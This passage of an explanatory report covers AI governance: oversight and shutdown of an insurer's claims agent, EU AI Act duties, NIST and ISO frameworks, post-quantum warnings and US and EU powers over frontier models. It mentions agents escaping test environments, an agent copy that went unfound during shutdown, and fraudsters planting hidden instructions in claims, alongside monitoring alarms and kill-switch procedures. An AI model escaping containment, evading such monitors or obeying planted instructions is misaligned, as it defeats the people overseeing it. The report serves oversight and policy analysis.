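| Launch | Project team | Head of claims | CISO, chief AI officer, general counsel | Chief executive, board | CISO, chief executive |
| Human review | Claims reviewers | Head of claims | Chief AI officer | CISO | Any reviewer, for the action under review |
| Monitoring | Security staff | CISO | Head of claims | Chief AI officer | On-call security staff |
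| Shutdown | On-call staff | Head of claims | Nobody beforehand | Chief executive, CISO, general counsel | Chief executive, if a shutdown would do more harm |

The head of claims is accountable for most of the work, but she doesn't set her own risk tier or run the monitoring that would expose her mistakes. If the chief information security officer (CISO) refuses a launch and the head of claims insists, the chief executive can overrule the CISO in writing, with notice to the board.

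### The limits of human review

Many companies would rely on a person to catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent takes 20,000 actions a day, counting every payment, letter and change to a record, and gets 0.1% of them wrong. That may well be better than the staff it replaced, but it still means 20 errors a day. A reviewer who samples 200 actions a day sees 1% of the total, so she can expect to find one error every five days, while the agent makes about 100 in that time.

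The chance that 200 random actions contain no error is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%, so she will find nothing on roughly four days out of five, however carefully she looks. After five days, there is still a 37% chance that she hasn't seen an error. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, she would have to check about 3,000 actions, which would take her 15 days. The agent would make 300 errors in that time. These figures assume that she recognises every error she checks, which is optimistic for someone who finds nothing wrong on most days.

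The insurer could check every action, but at half a minute each, 20,000 actions would take about 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. The insurer would lose much of the saving it bought the agent for, and tired reviewers would still miss things.

Random sampling does help show whether the agent is getting worse. If the error rate rose tenfold to 1%, the reviewer would find two errors a day on average and would have an 87% chance of finding at least one on the first day. The head of claims could then investigate. But the money has usually been paid out by the time the reviewer sees an error.

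The insurer would do better to use the same 200 checks on the actions that could do the most harm. If about 200 actions a day are payments above €500 or proposed refusals, the reviewer can examine all of them before they take effect. She may not find more errors this way, but she will find the ones that matter most to customers and the company. The other errors are mostly small, and the insurer can correct many of them later if it makes complaining easy.

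Errors also come in clusters, which don't show up in an average error rate. A bad update, or a hidden instruction that a fraudster copies into hundreds of claims, could cause 2,000 wrong actions in a morning. A person reading samples is too slow to catch this, so the insurer needs automated monitoring and a quick way to stop the agent.

### Monitoring and shutdown

In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies published ten practices for handling "SI control incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for advanced AI. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant real-world actions that the user did not intend, such as bypassing network restrictions, moving sensitive data or exploiting a flaw to gain access. The agencies wrote the guidance for training and evaluation, presumably with the summer's break-ins in mind, but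 they urge every organisation that uses such systems to adopt it.

The insurer can set up alarms based on those examples. Its software should alert the security team if the agent contacts an unfamiliar address, opens far more files than usual or keeps trying to do things it isn't permitted to do. It should also track ordinary business figures, such as payments per hour and the share of claims the agent proposes to refuse. A sudden change in these might be a sign of fraud or a faulty update, and the head of claims is more likely than a security analyst to know which.

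To shut the agent down, staff should cancel its account in the claims and payments systems rather than ask the agent or its supplier to stop. They should then cancel pending payments, save the logs and move urgent claims to people. If the insurer holds each payment for a few hours before sending it, staff can still cancel the most recent ones. Staff also have to find every copy of the agent, which OpenAI at first failed to do in July. A rehearsal twice a year would show whether the employee on call overnight knows what to do and believes she is allowed to do it.

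### What EU law requires of adopters

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, on AI literacy, is one of the two articles that matter most to adopters. It has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers AI systems at every level of risk. It originally required deployers to do what they could to ensure that staff who operate AI systems understood them well enough. Training had to suit the employees' knowledge and the people the system would affect, so a single online course for everybody was unlikely to be enough. In 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments to encourage such training. Parliament and the Council then negotiated the law known as the Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, so companies should check the amended article before relying on advice about the old one.

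Article 26 is much more demanding, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

The list includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't include handling home and motor claims, so Article 26 probably wouldn't cover the insurer's agent, even though the agent pays out money all day. If the insurer bought a system to price life insurance, it would have to:

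- follow the instructions of the provider, the company that supplies the system;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
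- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace;
- tell customers that the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them;
- cooperate with regulators.

Insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them. Article 27 also requires an assessment of the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. An adopter that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can also legally become a provider, with far heavier duties. This could happen if a manager at the insurer asked the claims agent to help price life policies.

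The requirement that overseers have authority is the most useful part of Article 26, because it makes it illegal for an adopter to appoint a reviewer who has no power. But adopters can ignore the requirement without penalty until December 2027, and it may never apply to a system like the claims agent.

### What NIST and ISO add

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers how an organisation runs itself, while the other three cover understanding, testing and treating the risks of particular systems. Under Govern, an organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, documents who does what, separates the roles of people who use a system from those who oversee it, plans for failures by suppliers, and retires old systems safely.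 Its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. All of this would apply to the claims agent whatever its legal class, so the framework is a better starting point for the insurer than Article 26. However, nobody checks whether companies that claim to follow the framework actually do.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, allows for such a check. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. Top management must assign responsibilities and review the results, and the organisation must assess risks, consider the effects on people, and carry out internal audits. An outside body can then certify the system. The certificate covers the management system and does not show whether any particular model is safe. A company can also choose which parts of its business to certify,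 and an insurer might certify only its marketing department, so a customer should read the stated scope.

### One owner or a committee

Surveys suggest that responsibility for AI is usually shared. *The state of AI* (McKinsey, 2025) surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. Among those whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance and 17% named the board. On average, respondents said that two leaders were in charge. In PwC's 2025 survey of 310 US business leaders, 56% said that technical teams such as IT, engineering and data now led their work on responsible AI. These teams, which build and run the systems, are the first line in the three lines model.

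An executive who is responsible for AI doesn't necessarily know the subject. EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 2025 and asked them to identify suitable controls for five AI risks. Only 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. Cisco's *2026 Data and Privacy Benchmark Study*, based on more than 5,200 technology and security professionals, found that about three-quarters of organisations had a dedicated AI governance body but only 12% considered it mature. The surveys all suggest that companies find it easier to create a role than to make it work. However, all four sponsors sell services or products to executives worried about AI, and the surveys can't show a trend because they asked different people different questions.

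The best argument for a single owner is speed. If a committee meets once a month, the claims agent takes 600,000 actions between meetings, about 600 of them wrong. A single owner can also find out what she needs to know without waiting for colleagues, and the company knows whom to ask after a failure.

An executive who owns an AI agent is judging her own project. If the head of claims has promised to cut costs by a fifth, she is likely to read a doubtful test result generously, and she may not know enough about security or discrimination law to notice what she has missed. She also won't see how her agent interacts with other executives' systems. The claims agent might pass its notes to another executive's pricing tool, where a small error in the notes could raise a customer's premium. A committee of the CISO, the general counsel and a few business heads is more likely to spot such problems.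 The company may also appoint an owner mainly to have someone to blame.

Committee members who don't feel strongly about a decision tend to defer to whoever does, and the minutes record only that the committee approved, so individual members can avoid responsibility. This is another case of Thompson's problem of many hands, and a company can create it deliberately.

On balance, the insurer should use a committee to set the rules and an owner to run each system. The committee would define the tiers, approve top-tier systems before launch and look for connections between them. The head of claims would make every later decision within those limits, including whether to stop a system. When the committee approves something, one named member, normally the chair, should sign for it and record any dissent. A system can go wrong in minutes, and this arrangement lets its owner act without waiting for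 the committee's monthly meeting, though no survey shows that it prevents more failures than others.

### Defence against attackers who use AI

The insurer's CISO would face new dangers even if the company stopped using its agent. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned business leaders that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". This is a forecast from agencies whose job is to look for threats, but it is broadly consistent with the hacking abilities that developers reported over the following months.

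The Five Eyes agencies called for faster patching, stronger access controls and preparation for incidents, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*. Cyber Daily reported that they also want companies to give their security leaders the authority to act. Security chiefs at companies that adopt AI often lack that authority because other departments own the systems they want to repair and lose money whenever one is taken offline.

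Companies need to install patches quickly because a software supplier reveals a flaw to everyone when it publishes the patch. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software, and AI helps them turn the difference into an attack faster. If a company installs patches once a month, each one waits about 15 days on average. That was tolerable when most attackers needed weeks to build an attack. A better rule would be to patch internet-facing systems within a day or two and the rest monthly. Staged access for defenders helps the insurer only once it has installed its suppliers' patches.

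Patching quickly has its own risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The CISO can reduce this danger by installing an update on a few machines first and waiting several hours before updating the rest. She needs an agreement with the other departments beforehand, because they will have no time to negotiate after a serious flaw becomes public.

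Some old systems have no patch available. The insurer might keep thirty years of claims on a server whose maker stopped issuing repairs long ago. The CISO can put the server on a separate network, cut its access to the internet, allow connections from only one closely watched machine and monitor all traffic. This works until somebody adds a new connection. Somebody could easily connect the claims agent so that it can look up old claims, but the agent also reads documents that strangers send in. The CISO therefore has to consider the company's own AI when she plans its defence against AI used by others.

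### The warnings about encryption

Late in 2026, governments asked executives to act on a threat but would not describe it. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without prior contact and lets a device check who wrote its software. Its security depends on very hard mathematical problems. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should resist such a computer.

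On 2 December, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. They still called on industry and government to upgrade quickly, and reminded companies in finance, healthcare and other critical sectors of their responsibility to provide secure services.

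The same day, NSA (2026) described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat". It told the owners of national security systems, which handle the government's most sensitive information, to speed up their move to the new methods immediately. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the government's advice in Anthropic's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms.

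Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two official descriptions, which sound contradictory, address different questions. Criminals probably can't break well-built encryption now, but the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Povolny's firm sells security products, but on this point he is only restating what the agencies wrote.

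Others have tried to guess the secret, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their hints. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him of a break in one widely used curve, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several common methods but doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). An executive should treat the hints as rumours from well-informed people.

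Some of the confusion came from a separate announcement two days earlier, when Anthropic published a new way for one of its models to attack some of the mathematics behind the replacements. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up, though the attack might seem a reason to wait. Cryptographers who reviewed the work found it very far from a practical attack. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, one of them, Daniele Micciancio, noted that a company that stopped its migration would be left with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Another recommended combining old and new methods, so that an attacker would have to break both.

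The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a test for how urgent this is. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the company needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old kind. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of the data will be exposed. The insurer holds medical reports that should stay private for 40 years, and it needs four years to migrate, which makes 44 years in total. Even if attackers need another 15 years to break the encryption, they could copy reports today and read them while the reports are still sensitive. A login code that expires in two minutes is at little risk until somebody can break the encryption immediately. No executive knows *z*, and the December statements suggest mainly that it is smaller than she thought.

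Deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography vary. New equipment for US national security systems must use it from 1 January 2027. Matishak and Martin report that President Trump's June executive order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the transition, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The Free Press Journal, however, gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and carry it out by 2035. None of these deadlines bind the insurer, but its suppliers will probably follow them.

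Soghoian rightly worries that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down, but the first steps in the NSA's release carry little risk. An organisation lists where it uses cryptography, assesses the risk, decides what to replace first, checks whether its suppliers are ready and stops buying devices that can't accept new algorithms. The NSA singles out the code that verifies a device's built-in software, because owners may never be able to change it after purchase. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the agency in effect advises operators to isolate and monitor systems they "cannot remediate immediately".

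At the insurer, the old claims server would be one of them. Replacing it might cost €3 million and take two years, and isolating it leaves some risk that a thief copies the medical reports. The head of claims should accept that risk explicitly in a signed document, or the chief executive should if the possible loss is too large for one department. The CISO shouldn't be the one to sign, because she doesn't control the claims budget and would become a convenient person to blame. The document should describe the danger in plain words, list the temporary protections, include the CISO's opinion even if she disagrees, and expire after six months. Whoever signed must then sign again, pay for the replacement or switch the server off.

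## What government officials can test, require and stop

The National Security Agency could direct the operators of national security systems to change their encryption, but it could only advise the Irish insurer. Officials' power over frontier models also varies. Some can only ask a developer to cooperate, others can demand information, and a few can fine the company or take its model off the market.

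| Authority | Test a model before release | Demand information | Fine | Restrict or withdraw a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | No | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | If the developer agrees | No | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | No | Yes | Mostly for breaking a rule or an earlier order | After a legal case or in a settlement |
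| California | No | Reports listed in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | No | Reports listed in the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| US Commerce Department | Only through the Center | Yes, under export control law | Yes, under export control law | Yes, by controlling exports |
| European Commission | No general right | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in the EU |
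| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff and probably as much experience of testing frontier models as any government body. Developers give it early access to models, sometimes with the safeguards turned off. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

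The institute can't demand a model, delay a release or punish a developer that ignores its findings. British ministers have talked about a law on frontier AI since 2024, but Parliament hasn't passed one. Developers cooperate partly because government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. But the developer chooses which version to share and how long the testers have. Like METR, the institute has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

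Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. CAISI has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. None of these agreements requires a company to get CAISI's approval before releasing a model.

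CAISI ultimately answers to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the letter suspending Claude Fable 5 in June. This puts it in an awkward position that the British institute does not share. A developer might reasonably wonder whether showing CAISI's testers a weakness could lead to an export order within days. That would make companies more careful about what they share, although the possibility of an order also gives them a reason to listen to CAISI.

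### Demanding information

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can send a company a civil investigative demand, much like a subpoena, and ask a judge to enforce it. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. In early October, she expected formal demands within weeks.

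Such demands can cover information that no voluntary evaluator can publish. For example, the FTC could ask for the findings that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, or for the name of the executive who approved the release of GPT-6 Astra. But it normally keeps the answers confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn nothing for years.

The FTC also has to show that the developer's conduct was an unfair or deceptive business practice. A developer that promised its customers secure testing and didn't provide it may have deceived them. The case is harder to make when a break-in happens at a company that had never dealt with the developer, though the developer's conduct might still count as unfair. The agency usually can't impose a fine for a first offence, but it can get strong terms in a settlement. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition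 for surveillance for five years after the FTC accused it of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters.

California and New York require AI developers to provide information regularly, even when nobody suspects wrongdoing. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so officials learn something about models that aren't sold outside the company. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

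The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, which takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The ban on false statements probably matters more, because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to check that the safety team does what the framework promises.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive developers' disclosures, and the attorney general will enforce the law. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The state will therefore be able to punish a developer for inadequate disclosure, but it won't be able to punish one for releasing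 a dangerous model if the developer properly disclosed the danger.

### Fining a company or withdrawing its model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act's rules, which had already applied for a year. Its AI Office can now also require documents from a developer. If these don't provide enough information, or if independent scientists on the Commission's advisory panel warn of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its ordinary interface, or to its source code.

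The Commission can then ask the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act this is a request, but a company that refuses risks a fine. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so most of these powers matter only once the model is on the market. They also apply less clearly to models that developers use only for their own research. For example, officials can't withdraw the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face from the market, because it isn't for sale.

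China's regulators act earlier. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices review the company's tests, can run their own and can order a service to stop. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies should put at least 1,000 test questions to a model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model should also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought not to answer.

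A Chinese official can therefore block a public launch far more easily than a British or American official can, and China has more power to stop a model than the EU does. But China designed that power largely for dangers other than hacking. Much of the assessment concerns political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

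The US Commerce Department can also stop a model. In June, its export control order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 worldwide. The order distinguished users by nationality rather than by what they were doing, because Congress wrote export controls to keep technology from foreigners. On its face, the order did not restrict domestic criminals, who could do as much harm with the model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

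On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice chairs are Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice among the outside participants.

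The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Within 120 days of that meeting, by about 12 February 2027, it should report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* cited a White House statement that the group itself had been set up for 120 days, so it may dissolve then unless Trump extends it.

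The members divided the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on carrying out the Accord. Michael's committee deals with how developers warn the government about breaches and other failures, Kupor's with critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's with law enforcement and responsibility. The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biology and technology with military uses, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, leads the study.

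The Force has no statutory authority or budget, as Stan pointed out when Trump announced it. It can't subpoena documents, inspect models or impose fines. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reported that the Force would consider how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. Under its charter, the Force will reportedly also consider whether Congress should require developers to report security breaches to the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

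Its leaders nevertheless warned AI companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The warning carries some weight because of the leaders' other jobs. Ferguson can investigate a company, and Michael's department can stop buying from it. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The companies also accepted dates for their promises under the Accord after meeting the Force in December, which suggests that officials can get some results by asking.

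Ferguson's two jobs are hard to combine. A developer that has just discovered a break-in might hesitate to describe it fully to a group whose vice chair is investigating the company. Ferguson might also find it harder to bring a case against companies whose cooperation the Force needs. He could avoid part of the problem by assigning the investigation to FTC staff who have no role in the Force and publishing a rule about what information may pass between those staff and the Force.

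It is also unclear whether the Force's leaders have the right expertise. Clayton defended the team's "diverse skill sets", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. His experience at the SEC is useful, and Michael's office works on military AI. It is less obvious why the head of federal personnel should lead on protecting power stations and water supplies. He can draw on specialists from other departments, but the Force has no budget, so it can't hire many of its own.

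Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* cites a Politico report that several influential Republican senators had not heard about the plans before the announcement, even though the Force's recommendations may need their votes.

### The Justice Department's task force

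Unlike the Force, the Justice Department can take companies and individuals to court. Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the department's own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. He designated Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss as co-chairs. The FBI and five of the department's divisions, including those for antitrust and national security, send representatives, according to ExecutiveGov.

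The task force's job is to coordinate, and it creates no new offence or penalty. It recommends which AI cases prosecutors should give priority, sorts out overlapping investigations, writes guidance on judging a company's compliance programme, and acts as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The guidance could affect companies' behaviour most, because prosecutors already consider the quality of a company's controls when they decide whether to charge it. A published list of what they expect from a developer would therefore give its security chief a strong argument for a bigger budget.

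If the task force asks, prosecutors around the country should notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They don't appear to need its approval. The National Law Review points out that notification still tends to slow investigations and gives defence lawyers someone in Washington to approach if they dislike what a local prosecutor is doing. To limit the delay, Blanche's memorandum lets prosecutors skip notification when the public is in imminent danger or they might lose evidence.

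Coordination should make it less likely that two offices make contradictory demands of the same company. It also helps political appointees learn of awkward cases early. The task force must advise on policies that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", which gives it an aim besides enforcing the law.

It also absorbed the AI task force that the previous attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced in January, including its staff and open cases. Trump had ordered that task force to be created in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. The officials who coordinate any prosecution of an AI developer could therefore also decide to sue California over its AI laws.

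### Officials as buyers and users

Government agencies also use AI, and their decisions about it can have more serious consequences than an insurer's. A faulty AI agent at a benefits office might cut off income to people who can't get it elsewhere. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US agencies' use of AI and requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer.

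The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and the person who accepts the remaining risk must sign the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, make sure a person can intervene, and offer people harmed by a decision a way to appeal it. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it.

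A chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system if she explains in writing why meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. She must track each waiver, review it every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget, and publish a summary. She can also exempt small, temporary pilots and decide that a use on the government's list of presumed high-impact cases isn't high-impact.

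Suppose a disaster agency wants a model to rank requests for emergency housing after a hurricane. Its chief AI officer might waive the full advance test because waiting for it would keep families in shelters for three more weeks. That could be a good decision, but she should keep the appeal process, because families are more likely to need it when the model hasn't been fully tested.

These waivers resemble a company's decision to accept residual risk, but they are better in that an identifiable official grants them and the public can read a summary. Under the memorandum, chief AI officers must also promote the use of AI, which weakens this safeguard. An officer whose superiors judge her by how many systems she launches has little reason to refuse a waiver, and no outside body has to approve it. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, which include some of the most dangerous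 uses of AI.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

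Officials said that a private company shouldn't decide what the armed forces may do within the law, particularly in an emergency. Amodei replied that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do with commercially available data.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation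 while it considered the case.

A buyer can refuse a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere. The government went further by using a security label that could drive away a supplier's other customers. If that pressure works, a developer can limit military use only as long as officials tolerate the limits. A developer's own limit is fairly weak even without that pressure, because the Defense Department can turn to a competitor the same evening. Congress could set a limit on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance that applied to every supplier and that the next defense secretary couldn't negotiate away.

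The dispute also matters for the Super Intelligence Force, because Michael, who led the department's side of the negotiations with Anthropic, is now designing the system through which the company would warn the government about its own failures. Anthropic's leaders signed the Accord in September, so the two sides can evidently still work together, but choosing someone less partisan would have made frank warnings easier.

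### Self-policing, mandatory law and market access

Trump wants AI companies to police themselves. He regards AI as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market, and he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would expose the country to its adversaries. He expects oversight to develop through discussion with the companies, as he says happened with risk models in finance.

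He may also let the companies create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have had one for decades. It writes rules and can fine or expel members. It works because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because the SEC can overrule it. Without such a law, an AI company expelled from its organisation could carry on as before.

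OpenAI called on 9 September for mandatory national safety rules. A few days later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Congress and the president were in no hurry to adopt them. Supporters of a national law argue that it would bind every developer, so no company would lose business by being careful. That would weaken the excuse Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge. A national law would also spare companies from following a different law in each state.

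Amodei followed his September essay on slowing development with principles for legislation, and his company, Anthropic, shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular review by registered evaluators. The government could block a model only in narrow circumstances, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Officials would have to foresee a near-term disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion, and that would be caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

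Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, having lost a product for 18 days because of a letter that didn't explain the problem. It also has a commercial interest in making its models difficult to stop, though the clause could still be sensible. A judge would make officials produce evidence but might need days to understand it, and a model that is already breaking into hospital computer systems could do a lot of damage in that time.

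The EU holds that regulators must control access to the market. It treats a frontier model somewhat like a car or a medicine. The company that profits from selling it must make it safe enough, and officials can take it off the market otherwise. The argument is that a large developer may simply pay a fine, whereas losing all its European customers would hurt its business.

Some members of Congress want to give US officials similar powers. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June with bipartisan support, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that such an emergency order could also cover development and internal use, which the EU's powers do not. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to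 shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after a system has caused certain catastrophes.

Self-policing has the advantage in expertise because developers know their own models best, but OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in June and didn't recognise the danger. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, told Associated Press that models are getting harder to oversee as they become more powerful. That is a reason to have more people checking them, including some from outside the company. A mandatory law can use private evaluators, as Anthropic's draft does, while the EU approach needs officials who can tell when an evaluator is wrong. Governments can hire such people, as the British institute has done, but they have to compete with companies that pay far more.

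Companies can also act faster than legislatures. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other, while the EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to fines for developers of general-purpose models. A law that names particular tests could be out of date before it takes effect. But officials with the right powers can act quickly. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 within days of its launch. Legislators can decide who may stop a model and on what evidence, and leave the technical standards to an agency that can revise them every few months.

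Chief executives have a conflict of interest when they police their own companies, because accepting risks can earn them revenue. This is a better argument against self-policing than one executive's personal conduct, which proves little about safety practices at other companies.

Officials have conflicts of interest too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after Trump lobbied the directors. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports, though nobody has established that they did. Several proposals would give his department the power to halt a model, and a secretary with a stake in one developer's success could use that power against its rivals or fail to use it when that developer's own model should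 be halted. Published reasons and a right of appeal would protect against this better than trusting officials or executives to be impartial.

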